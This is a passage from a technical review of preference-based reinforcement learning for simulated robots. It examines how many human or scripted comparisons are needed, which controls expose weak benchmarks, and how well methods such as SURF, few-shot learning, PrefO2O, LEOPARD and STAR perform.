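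Shin and colleagues' results fit this. They trained AWR with zero reward and with a constant equal to the average true reward. On all five Hopper datasets, where falling ends the episode, training with the average worked better than training with zero. On the recordings of random hopping, the average scored 130, compared with 29 for zero and 123 for the true reward. On the Half-Cheetah, whose episodes always run to full length, neither constant was consistently better. A learned reward has an arbitrary offset, which can help by accident. The constant control should therefore include both zero and the average learned reward.

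The next table shows each control beside the corresponding policy trained on comparisons. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the true-reward policy gets 100. The control scores are calculated from the average returns in the paper. All results use AWR and three runs.

| Recordings | Zero reward | Average reward | Reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 10 | 13 | 94 |
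| Medium maze | −11 | −16 | 86 |
| Half-Cheetah, random movement | 80 | 80 | 114 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium skill | 95 | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 83 | 104 | 94 |

The mazes give good evidence that a few comparisons can be enough for a simple task. The policies there learned from only 10 to 15 comparisons and scored far higher than policies trained with any constant reward. The medium-skill Half-Cheetah gives weaker evidence. Its score of 103 is higher than either maze score, but a constant reward already reached 97. On the medium-skill Hopper, the comparisons did worse than a constant reward.

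A useful summary is the share of the available improvement that the comparisons supplied:

(learned reward − best control) / (true reward − best control)

For the small maze this is (94 − 13)/(100 − 13), or about 93%. For the medium-skill Half-Cheetah, the denominator is only 3 points, less than the likely variation between runs, so those recordings can't be used to measure label efficiency with this algorithm.

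The algorithm matters because recordings that are a good test for one algorithm can be a poor one for another. The next table shows returns on recordings made while a Half-Cheetah trained to a medium level of skill.

| Offline algorithm | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| BCQ | 3,400 | 2,659 | 3,185 |
| BEAR | 4,998 | 3,920 | 4,283 |
| CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 |

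The reward hardly affects performance with AWR, but performance with CQL depends almost entirely on it. A control published for one algorithm therefore can't replace a new control run with another.

### Why wrong rewards can work

The problem goes beyond constant rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra, Kolobov and Cheng (2023) found that offline algorithms produced good policies on many benchmark datasets even when the reward was random or the negative of the true reward. Online reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to a wrong reward, because an agent that can try anything will usually find a way to maximise it.

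They explain the result by a combination of two causes. First, offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions the recordings don't cover, because the estimated values of those actions are unreliable. This pessimism gives a policy an incentive to remain in recorded situations over the long run, which they call the survival instinct. Second, the recordings are biased towards competent behaviour. In a Hopper dataset, for example, a run that ends in a fall contributes few steps, while a run that stays upright contributes many. A policy that keeps to situations with many recorded steps must therefore stay upright, whatever the reward.

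This undermines a common kind of claim about label efficiency. If a paper reports that 50 comparisons reach 95% of the true-reward score on such a dataset, those comparisons may have contributed very little, and the same could be true of 5,000. For the same reason, a flat curve in a sweep over budget sizes can mean either that the smallest budget was already enough or that the labels never mattered, and only the controls can distinguish these cases.

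When a true reward exists, its negative makes a good fifth control. If a policy trained on the negative reward still passes, the recordings are unsuitable for choosing a budget. Recordings of varied or aimless behaviour, or of several tasks, are better because the policy has to use the reward to decide what to imitate. Choi and colleagues' recordings passed a similar check that used zero reward.

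Survival instinct complicates measurement but can help in use, because a robot trained on recordings of competent behavior may behave acceptably even when its reward model is poor. If so, its owners did not need to collect the comparisons.

### Initial labels, batch size and tuning

Even a valid task can give a misleading curve if only the number of comparisons changes. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* includes a small test of this on the random Half-Cheetah recordings. The system starts with some randomly chosen comparisons and adds a batch in each round, picked either at random or by disagreement, taking the pairs on which seven separately trained reward models disagree most.

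The totals below assume 15 rounds, the number listed for the main Half-Cheetah results. The settings are in the second and third columns, and the rows are sorted from smallest total to largest.

| Total comparisons | Initial | Added per round | Score, random choice | Score, choice by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 50 | 5 | 19.9 | 31.1 |
| 175 | 25 | 10 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| 200 | 50 | 10 | 34.2 | 41.6 |
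| 250 | 100 | 10 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| 350 | 50 | 20 | 26.9 | 32.5 |

When comparisons are chosen at random, the score rises up to 250 comparisons and falls at 350. When they are chosen by disagreement, the score is highest at 200, the default setting. The paper suggests that the number of training iterations and other settings suited batches of ten but not batches of 20. Hejna and colleagues suspected a similar tuning problem in their reward-model baseline.

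How much it helped to choose later comparisons carefully depended on the number of initial comparisons. Choosing them by how much the reward models disagreed gained 7.4 points over choosing at random with 50 initial comparisons, but less than one point with 25 or 100. According to the paper, 25 were probably too few to make the models' disagreements informative, and 100 were enough to train a good reward model even with random choice.

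Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each score is an interquartile mean of three runs, which gives the middle run two-thirds of the weight, and the paper reports no measure of spread. It also doesn't explain the scale of the scores. If they are raw returns, the scores in the table span about 22 points, while the gap between a random policy and the true-reward policy is 297 points.

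A fair sweep gives every dataset size the same amount of tuning. The simplest way is to try the same few training lengths at each size and keep the one whose model best predicts held-out comparisons. Choosing by true return uses information that won't be available in practice, and that information can help more than many extra labels would. The held-out comparisons count toward the label budget because someone has to label them.

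### From a scripted teacher to people

The budget from a scripted pilot is a starting point, since people make mistakes, declare ties and sometimes want something different from what the true reward measures. B-Pref's experiments with flawed teachers give a first idea of how such behavior affects learning. Wrong answers often led to poor policies, while ties and skipped pairs did much less harm. On Quadruped, a teacher that declared ties or skipped uninformative pairs was more useful than one that always picked a winner.

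Lee and colleagues tested each flaw separately, but a person may have several at once. A pilot can combine them without taking any human time, for example by flipping 10% of answers and also declaring ties between similar segments. If 400 comparisons are enough with perfect answers but 1,000 are needed with flawed ones, it is safer to plan for 1,000.

Showing a judge some pairs twice, with left and right swapped, gives an estimate of the judge's error rate. If each answer is independently wrong with probability e, the two answers will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 18% therefore suggests an error rate of about 10%. The test only detects inconsistency, so it would miss a judge who consistently prefers the worse option.

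*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of people with a scripted teacher. The team trained a Walker to stand, walk and run with a version of PEBBLE, using 1,000 comparisons per task and ten seeds. Labelling ended after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps. The table gives normalised returns averaged over each period.

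| Task | People, while labelling | Scripted, while labelling | People, afterwards | Scripted, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human and scripted labels seemed equally good until labelling ended, after which the scripted labels did better on every task. A pilot that stopped at 190,000 steps would have missed the difference. Metcalf and colleagues think that people found it harder to guide the policy once its behaviour was close to the target. Or people may have wanted slightly different behaviour. The scripted teacher chooses its labels using the same reward that measures the result, so it has an advantage over people who prefer a different way of walking. In one example of the walk that people taught, both feet left the ground, which makes it a run.

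At the start, when people and the scripted teacher judged the same random-looking clips, the human labels produced better policies after 20,000 more steps (0.87 against 0.69 on the walking task). The two sources agreed on only 75% of those pairs, and on 58% for running, where the human labels still did slightly better. Disagreement with the true reward is therefore a poor measure of how useful a person's answers are. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties explain the early advantage. People sometimes declared a tie, while the scripted teacher always picked a winner, even between clips that were almost equally bad.

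These human labels also took an unusual amount of work to collect. Each one was the majority choice of 50 people, and the researchers collected twice as many pairs as they used. A thousand labels for one task therefore took about 100,000 answers, or 80 to 140 hours of work at three to five seconds each. A single judge's labels would probably be noisier. Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help, since after one round of labelling it gave 0.56 on the walking task, against 0.87 for a random selection of pairs.

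On a very simple task, the choice of judge may matter less. In a pilot by Shin and colleagues, six people taught an agent where to go in the medium maze. Each person judged 15 randomly chosen comparisons, and the six resulting policies scored between 116 and 123, compared with 135 for a policy trained on the true reward and about 35 for one trained on zero reward.

Which answers are wrong can matter more than how many are wrong. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers for pairs in which the racing car stayed on the road in both clips. Policies trained on plain preferences got much worse, but the one trained with reasons lost less return and still kept off the grass, because these pairs had only weak labels. When the errors affected pairs in which a car left the road, every method failed, though reasons gave some protection up to an error rate of about 10%. A teacher that flips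 answers uniformly would not reveal this weakness. For a task with dangerous mistakes, the pilot should include a test with errors concentrated on the pairs that show those mistakes.

The same experiments give measured labelling times. The last column multiplies the first judge's average by 800 comparisons.

| What the judge could answer | First judge | Second judge | Time for 800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
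| Left or right | 7.1 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 95 minutes |
| Left, right or tie | 7.4 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 98 minutes |
| Left, right or tie, with a reason | 7.9 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 105 minutes |

These answers took about twice as long as those of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. Each reason added less than a second, far less than an extra comparison would take, but both judges understood the labelling rules well and newcomers may be slower. Individual times varied by almost as much as the averages themselves. A short trial with the actual judge and clips will give a more accurate plan than either set of figures. The plan should allow time for breaks, repeated pairs and "can't tell" answers.

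### The assumed basis of human choices

The number of human comparisons needed also depends on how the software interprets them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested this on a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid to its destination. The researchers first taught participants the rewards as amounts of money, then asked each for 40 to 50 comparisons. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

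They fitted rewards to the same answers, assuming either that people choose by summed reward or that they choose by regret. The regret assumption predicted held-out answers only slightly better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%.

The difference mattered more when data were scarce. The researchers split the comparisons at random into equal parts and learned a separate reward from each. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. With parts of about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model. With parts of 181 or more, both models always did, so someone who tested only those sizes would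 have concluded that the assumption made little difference.

Summed reward did this well only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, its policies were worse than random ones. A set of pairs that is enough under one assumption may therefore be too small under another.

A size sweep can include both assumptions without new labels, by fitting each model to the same nested subsets. The advantage of regret may be smaller for robots than in the delivery game, where regret can be estimated well because the reward is linear with known features and the best policy is easy to calculate. With 50 comparisons, contrastive preference learning, which applies the regret assumption to robot tasks, did worse than behaviour cloning in Taranovic and colleagues' experiments.

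## Methods that need fewer comparisons

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a method that learns the same behaviour from fewer comparisons has to get the remaining information elsewhere. Published methods draw on five other sources, each with its own drawback.

| Source of the missing information | What it costs instead |
|---|---|
| Better questions | Extra reward models, and pairs that people may find harder to judge |
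| Comparisons from other tasks | Labels for those tasks, and often their true rewards |
| Unlabelled behaviour | Computing time, and recordings that cover the new task |
| Demonstrations | Someone, or some program, that can already do the task |
| Regularisation (limits on what the networks may learn) | More settings to tune, and less freedom to learn unusual rewards or behaviour |

Every method also adds an assumption, and the saving can disappear when that assumption is wrong.

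### Better questions

The usual way to choose pairs is ensemble disagreement. The software trains several reward models on the same comparisons, each from different random starting weights. For each candidate pair, every model predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the first segment. The judge then compares the pairs for which these predictions have the largest standard deviation.

Suppose three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and all predict 0.5 for another. Both sets of predictions average 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.33 and 0. Whichever option the judge prefers in the first pair, at least one model will have to change a lot. All three models already give even odds for the second pair, so an answer about it would probably be less informative.

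Training a few extra reward models takes little compute, but people can find the chosen pairs hard to judge. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical to people because the robot's joint positions differed only slightly. A neural network can react strongly to differences that people can't see. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs, which still counted towards the label budget, and mixed in more pairs chosen at random. With a scripted teacher, which can always tell two segments apart, choosing pairs by disagreement helped on some robot-arm tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

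Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement relies on reward models disagreeing where they are wrong, but models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, where the spoon nearly always approached from the front, every model in an ensemble could have learned the same faulty rule about distance. The models would then have agreed about a spoon behind the patient's head, and the software would not have selected that case for comparison. Optimal experimental design has a similar weakness, because it can detect gaps only in the features it is given.

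A comparison can also improve the reward model without helping the policy. Late in training, an agent's stored experience still includes its early falls. Comparing two of them may settle a disagreement between reward models, but a policy that has learned to walk no longer visits those states. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QPA, makes two main changes:

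1. The software draws segments only from the agent's most recent attempts, and picks among them at random.
2. When the agent learns from stored experience, each batch mixes recent steps with steps from the whole store, so that learning concentrates on behaviour the judge has just seen.

These changes need very little extra computing, but they give the reward model no new comparisons of behaviour that the policy has abandoned. An error about that behaviour can remain until it leads the policy back there and the judge can correct it. Such a return matters little in a simulator but may matter more on a physical robot. QPA also depends on recent behaviour being varied enough to be worth comparing. If the agent keeps repeating one bad movement, every pair shows that movement twice, and an older clip of something better would be more useful.

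### Comparisons from other tasks

Opening a window and opening a drawer both involve reaching for a handle and pulling or pushing it the right way. A reward model that has learned one of these tasks should therefore need fewer comparisons to learn the other. Few-shot preference learning, Hejna and Sadigh's method, builds on this idea with an algorithm called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Pre-training looks for starting weights ψ that minimise

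Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where L is the usual preference loss, Dᵢ is the set of comparisons for earlier task i, and α is the size of a training step. The expression ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) gives the weights after one training step on task i. The starting weights do not have to be a good reward model for any task, as long as one step from them leads to a good model for each. The hope is that a few steps will also be enough for a new task.

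During online training, the software resets the reward model to ψ after every labelling session and refits it to all the comparisons collected so far for the new task. A version that started from ψ but continued training without resets did worse.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new Meta-World tasks, each with a twentieth of the largest budget in the PEBBLE experiments (2,500 comparisons instead of 50,000, for example). The method solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, and on every task except Button Press it matched SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE could not learn a meaningful policy from the reduced budgets. On three tasks, halving the few-shot method's reduced budget barely changed the result.

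The twentyfold saving applies only to the new task. Pre-training used ten earlier tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 scripted comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons. If those count the same as later comparisons, saving 47,500 on each new task would make up for them after 32 tasks, and saving 9,500 would take 158 tasks. A program supplied the labels for free, but it needed a true reward for all 250 variations, and many of the recordings came from policies that could already do the tasks. Someone with a new robot probably lacks the rewards and recordings that a laboratory with a large set of simulated tasks has.

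Hejna and Sadigh also chose the factor of 20 in advance rather than measuring it, and found that it worked. Nobody had established that PEBBLE needed its full budgets, so the real ratio between the two methods could be larger or smaller.

Pre-training can be a disadvantage when the new task has a different kind of solution from the earlier ones. With human comparisons, PEBBLE failed to close a window but made some progress on closing a door, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. The pre-trained reward model gave higher rewards for taking hold of the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh cite door closing as a case where pre-training restricts the reward model too much, and they expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very unlike the earlier ones.

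Few-shot learning also depends on accurate answers, because each answer has a large influence. Four people each answered 48 comparisons on a simple reaching task, and the method beat PEBBLE for all of them. Performance began to fall when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

*PrefO2O* goes further and uses no human comparisons on the new task. It starts with 100 human comparisons on each of a few related tasks, usually three, which take less than an hour to collect. The method then makes its own labels for the new task:

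1. A network turns each segment into a short vector. Subtracting one segment's vector from the other's gives a description of the pair.
2. A second network compresses these descriptions so that pairs from different tasks overlap while pairs with different answers stay apart.
3. As the agent practises the new task, an algorithm called optimal transport matches its unlabelled pairs to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks. It does this by comparing the distances between pairs within each group.
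4. Each new pair takes the answer that has the most support among its matches.

For example, suppose a new pair matches three old pairs with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge preferred the first segment in the two strongest matches and the second in the weakest. The new label is "first", with a confidence of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The software multiplies this confidence by a measure of how familiar the pair looks. If the second network reconstructs the pair about as accurately as an average old pair, the familiarity measure is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The label then gets a weight of about 0.33 in the Bradley-Terry loss.

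The reward model from the earlier tasks is also the starting point for the new task's reward model, and the rest of the training uses PEBBLE. On simulated arm and walking tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on scripted comparisons from the new task, and sometimes better. When the earlier comparisons came from a different robot, success fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, the policies stacked one cube on another in seven of ten attempts and put an object in a container in six of ten. Policies trained with PEARL, an earlier transfer method, succeeded in two of ten attempts at stacking and one of ten at the container task.

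In the same experiments, few-shot learning did poorly even though it also received 100 human comparisons on the new task. *PrefO2O* attributes this to the small number of comparisons from earlier tasks. It says few-shot learning originally used roughly ten thousand, but Hejna and Sadigh describe using 1.5 million. The 300 comparisons used here are about one five-thousandth of that. The experiment shows that few-shot learning does not work with a small set of human comparisons, but it gives little evidence of how the method performs with the data it was designed for.

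PrefO2O assumes that people want similar things in the old and new tasks. Suppose judges always preferred the faster approach when a robot was pushing blocks, and the new task is to set down a full glass. The matching would still produce labels, but they would probably favour speed, and there would be no human answers from the new task to correct them. Collecting about 50 comparisons on the new task to check the borrowed labels would catch a mistake like this, but the method could then no longer be described as needing none.

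### Unlabelled behaviour

An agent may record a million steps while the judge sees only a few thousand of them. SURF, which Park, Seo and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses some of the unseen steps by adding two kinds of training data to PEBBLE.

The first method is pseudo-labelling, which SURF uses. The reward model predicts the judge's answer for unlabelled pairs, and the software treats confident predictions as real answers. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a prediction of 0.98 would become a label and a prediction of 0.7 would not. SURF also crops labelled pairs, cutting a shorter piece out of each segment and keeping the judge's answer.

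A pseudo-label adds no new information about what the judge wants. It can still help if behaviour falls into natural groups, such as walking and lying down, because a few real labels can then show how the reward model should score every member of a group. But if the model is confident and wrong, it trains on its own mistake and becomes more confident. This risk is greater when comparisons are few, which is also when extra labels would help most. Cropping can create false labels too. If a robot spends 40 steps on the ground and then stands up, the judge may prefer the segment because of its last ten steps, and the label would then not apply to a crop that leaves them out.

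*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* trains a network on unlabelled steps to learn how the environment behaves. The network turns a state and action into a vector and learns to predict the vector for the next state. The reward model takes the state-action vector as its input. Training alternates between this prediction task and fitting the comparisons. States that lead to similar futures get similar vectors, so a comparison involving one also affects the scores of the others.

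With 50 comparisons, this raised the normalised return from 0.21 with PEBBLE to 0.66 on Walker, and from 0.38 to 0.83 on Quadruped. PEBBLE needed five to twenty times as many comparisons to reach the same scores. The unlabelled steps were already in the agent's memory. The comparison with PEBBLE is fairer than most because one team ran both methods with the same teacher.

The added assumption is that the features that help to predict the future are also the ones that matter to the judge. This is reasonable for walking, where posture and speed affect both what happens next and what the judge prefers. It would fail if the judge cared which of two bins a robot used and the bins differed only in colour, which has no effect on how objects move. The network could discard the colour, and the reward model would then have to recover it from the comparisons alone. With camera images, the network may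 also use its capacity to predict details that don't matter to the judge, such as shadows or a moving background.

Behaviour known in advance to be poor can still help train a reward model. Muslimani and Taylor (2024) use it this way in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, with a method called sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP). They collect recordings of low-quality behaviour, give every step the lowest possible reward, which they take to be zero, and train the reward model to predict it. The agent also trains on these recordings before the first labelling session, which encourages it to try something different. The judge then doesn't have to use comparisons to teach the reward model that obviously poor behaviour is bad.

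SDP gives the same reward to every step of a bad recording, including any good steps. Suppose a robot arm reaches a drawer, takes hold of the handle and fails to pull. Giving the whole attempt a reward of zero trains the reward model to treat reaching for the handle as worthless, which later comparisons have to correct. Recordings of random movement are safer than recordings of near misses because they contain fewer useful steps. The method also needs a minimum reward that suits the task, since zero would rate bad behaviour too highly in a task whose rewards are mostly negative.

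Yang and colleagues use unlabelled recordings to prepare for many possible rewards at once. Their pre-training learns two functions, F and B, whose product estimates how much time an agent will spend in each future situation:

M(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)

Here M is the expected number of future visits to state s′ with action a′, with later visits counting for less, after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for instruction z. Once the agent can predict these visits, it can evaluate the policy under any reward function by adding up the rewards it expects to receive.

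To use comparisons, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in B. Let b₁ and b₂ be the averages of B over the two segments. Under the paper's conditions, the probability that the judge prefers the first segment becomes

P = exp(z · b₁) / (exp(z · b₁) + exp(z · b₂))

The same vector z describes the judge's preferences and specifies what the policy should do. With B fixed, the loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Suppose z = (2, 1), b₁ = (0.8, 0.1) and b₂ = (0.2, 0.4). The dot products of z with b₁ and b₂ are 1.7 and 0.8, and P is 0.71.

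A few hundred numbers are far fewer than the weights of a neural network, but they are still a lot to learn from 50 comparisons. For a linear reward with 200 features and a typical information value of w = 0.2, the error formula √(d/(nw)) gives 0.7 with 2,000 comparisons and 4.5 with 50, which is much larger than most useful reward differences. If the method works with so few comparisons, it is probably because only some directions of z matter for a given task, or a roughly correct z is enough to produce a good policy.

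Yang and colleagues also tried fitting an ordinary reward model first and calculating z from its rewards. When a Walker had to run or flip, the learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the policies did much worse than those that used the true reward. This supports their decision to search for z directly. However, they found that the best z in the direct search could lie far from the vectors of the recorded segments. Their full method therefore adjusts F and B along with z, which makes the problem non-convex and once again requires fitting many more weights to the comparisons.

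If the reward is not a weighted sum of B's features, no z describes the task. For example, if B recorded only speed and the judge liked a medium pace, every weight would make the robot move as fast or as slowly as it could, however many comparisons the judge gave. Fine-tuning could add the missing feature only if the comparisons showed that it mattered. The recordings also have to include the behaviour that the new task needs, because the pre-trained policy learned everything it can do from them.

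### Demonstrations

Comparisons can tell an agent which of its attempts is better, but they can't show it something it has never tried. A demonstration can. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, introduced LEOPARD, a method that treats each good demonstration as better than everything the agent does. If d is a demonstration and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the agent's attempts, the probability of choosing the demonstration is

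P = exp(R(d)) / (exp(R(d)) + exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) + …)

where R is the total reward. With one attempt, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the demonstration has a reward of 5 and three attempts each have a reward of 2, P is 0.87. The reward model trains to increase this probability along with the probabilities of any ordinary comparisons. A single demonstration therefore provides a comparison with every attempt the agent makes, and nobody has to watch the attempts. LEOPARD can also use rankings of the demonstrations, and bad demonstrations, which it treats as worse than the agent's behaviour.

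Brown and colleagues tested it on four tasks, with 16 runs for each combination of feedback. They chose a number of comparisons and a number of good demonstrations that each gave moderate results alone, then used half of each for the mixture. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training, with standard errors.

| Feedback | Half-Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
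| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |

The mixture did better than comparisons alone on every task, though the difference on Lunar Lander is small. Good demonstrations alone did better than the mixture on Lunar Lander and Ant and worse on the other two tasks, but all of these differences except the one on Lunar Lander are well within the uncertainty. The results suggest that comparisons can replace some of the demonstrations, but not that adding comparisons makes demonstrations much more effective. The Cliff Walking averages leave out very bad runs, including three of the 16 with good demonstrations alone and two of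 the 16 with the mixture.

LEOPARD did much better than the common practice of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. On Half-Cheetah, that approach reached 1,540 at its best setting, compared with 5,650 for LEOPARD. One likely reason is that LEOPARD keeps training on the demonstrations throughout, while a system that moves on to comparisons can lose what it learned from the demonstrations.

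These experiments understate how hard demonstrations are to collect, because the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. A person has to operate the robot, which may be harder than judging clips and may be impossible for a Half-Cheetah or a backflip. LEOPARD also trains the reward model to score demonstrations above the agent's attempts even once the agent is better than the demonstrator, which can pull the agent back towards worse behaviour. Real comparisons could correct this if there were enough of them. Treating bad demonstrations as worse than the agent's attempts can also be wrong, because an untrained agent can be just as bad. Brown and colleagues had to stop doing this on Cliff Walking, where agents often walk off the cliff.

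### Regularisation: STAR

With few comparisons, a reward model can fit every answer and still be wrong about new segments. Training then pushes the policy toward actions whose reward the model overestimates. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits both problems without adding new information about the task.

Their change to the reward model is label smoothing. An ordinary label says that the judge prefers one segment with probability 1. STAR uses 1 − ε, where ε is a small smoothing parameter. Let g be the reward gap between the preferred segment and the rejected one, and let P = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) be the predicted probability of the judge's answer. The best gap follows in three steps:

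1. The loss for the pair is −(1 − ε) log P − ε log(1 − P).
2. Its slope with respect to g is P − (1 − ε).
3. The slope is zero when P = 1 − ε, which gives g = log((1 − ε)/ε).

Without smoothing, ε is 0 and the slope is P − 1, which is negative for every finite gap, so training always widens the gap. With STAR's setting of ε = 0.05, the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of log 19, or 2.94. Widening the gap to 10 would reduce the ordinary loss from 0.05 to almost zero but increase the smoothed loss from 0.20 to 0.50.

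Even without smoothing, the gap between two segments' total scores is limited in practice, because STAR's reward models score each step between −1 and 1. Two 50-step segments can therefore differ by at most 100, or 2 per step. Smoothing lowers the target gap to about 0.06 per step.

Smoothing applies the same target gap to every pair. If the judge prefers C to B, B to A and C to A, the three gaps cannot all be 2.94, because the gap between C and A is the sum of the other two. Total loss is lowest when the gaps are about 2.3 between neighbours and 4.6 between C and A. When C is far better than A, smoothing understates the difference. LiRE's linear formula instead widens gaps at the top of the scale, and it also improved results, so a smaller gap is not always better.

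Bai and colleagues found that too large an ε biased the reward model, and that the best amount of smoothing was smaller for tasks with more comparisons. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues mostly used larger comparison budgets, which may explain why they saw little benefit from training towards 95% confidence (equivalent to ε = 0.05).

STAR's other change concerns the action values that guide the policy. These estimates contain errors, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose error is positive. Training then copies the error into the values of earlier states. STAR trains a second, conservative estimate Q̂ that looks ahead only to actions in the agent's recorded experience. It combines their values with

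β log E[exp(Q̂/β)]

where E is an average over recorded actions and β is a constant. (The paper's formula puts 1/β outside the exponential, but the limits it describes fit only the form shown here.) If two recorded actions have values of 2 and 4, the result is close to 4 for a very small β, 3.43 for β = 1 and close to 3 for a very large β. An untried action with an estimate of 9 has no effect. The policy then pays a penalty for moving away from the actions that Q̂ favours.

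On Cheetah-run, STAR overestimated the true value by 7%, compared with 32% for SURF and 25% for MRN (Meta-Reward-Net), a 2022 method that adjusts its reward model partly to improve the action values. The penalty hurts performance when good behaviour requires actions the agent has not tried, because it keeps the policy close to actions the agent already takes. It also can't correct a wrong reward, so if the reward model overrates a recorded action, the conservative estimate overrates it too.

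Bai and colleagues tested the method with a perfect scripted teacher and five runs per task. They used 100 comparisons for Cheetah-run, Button Press and Window Open, 200 for Walker-walk, 1,000 for Quadruped-walk and 4,000 for Sweep Into. Removing each change separately gave these results.

| Task | Measure | STAR | Without smoothing | Without the policy penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
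| Cheetah-run | Return | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open | Success | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep Into | Success | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

Both changes helped on all three tasks, and the policy penalty helped more. The next table compares STAR with other methods. Each score is the method's result divided by the result of SAC trained on the true reward, averaged over three tasks in each collection.

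| Method | Control Suite | Meta-World | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |

STAR's mean is 34.8% higher than MRN's. Despite its perfect Meta-World score, STAR succeeded only 65% of the time on Window Open and 81% on Sweep Into in the first table. If those are the same runs, SAC must also have failed fairly often on at least one of the three tasks. Because the score is divided by SAC's, weak SAC performance makes the reduction in comparisons look larger than it is.

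The claimed 29.7% gain in offline training should be read with similar care. Those experiments used 100 to 1,000 real human comparisons per task. STAR averaged 58.7 on four maze tasks and 91.5 on four walking and hopping tasks, while the strongest competing method, DTR, averaged 55.9 and 88.7, so STAR's gain across the eight tasks was about 4%. On four robot-arm tasks, STAR averaged 77.0, lower than Inverse Preference Learning at 79.3.

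Bai and colleagues also taught four new behaviours, including a Hopper backflip, with 50 human comparisons each. Lee and colleagues had already used PEBBLE to teach a Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, so this result does not show that Bai and colleagues' method needs fewer comparisons either.

### Why SURF fell below PEBBLE

SURF adds extra training data to PEBBLE to reduce the number of comparisons needed, and Park and colleagues reported that it clearly improved on PEBBLE. In the STAR experiments, however, SURF scored lower than PEBBLE on both collections of tasks, so it seems to have used comparisons less effectively there.

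Scarce labels may be one reason SURF did worse than PEBBLE. With only 100 comparisons, the reward model may make wrong predictions with high confidence, and SURF then trains on them. If so, the gap should be larger on the arm tasks, where two of the three budgets were tiny compared with those in the original PEBBLE experiments. Instead, it was 0.15 on the walking tasks and 0.05 on the arm tasks. This pattern is hard to interpret, though, because PEBBLE did so badly on the arm tasks that SURF had less room to fall below it.

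The settings could also be responsible. Bai and colleagues gave every method the same network design, learning rate and batch size, and used the public code for SURF. Sharing settings removes one source of unfairness, but it can add another because values that suit one method may not suit another. SURF also requires a setting for how confident a prediction must be before it becomes a label, and one for how much weight that label gets. The best values probably depend on the number of comparisons, as STAR's best ε did. MRN may have had an advantage here, since two of STAR's developers also helped to develop it.

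Some of the difference may also be due to chance. Each average covers three tasks with five runs per task, and the table of means gives no measure of spread. Several failed SURF runs on a single task could account for much of the difference.

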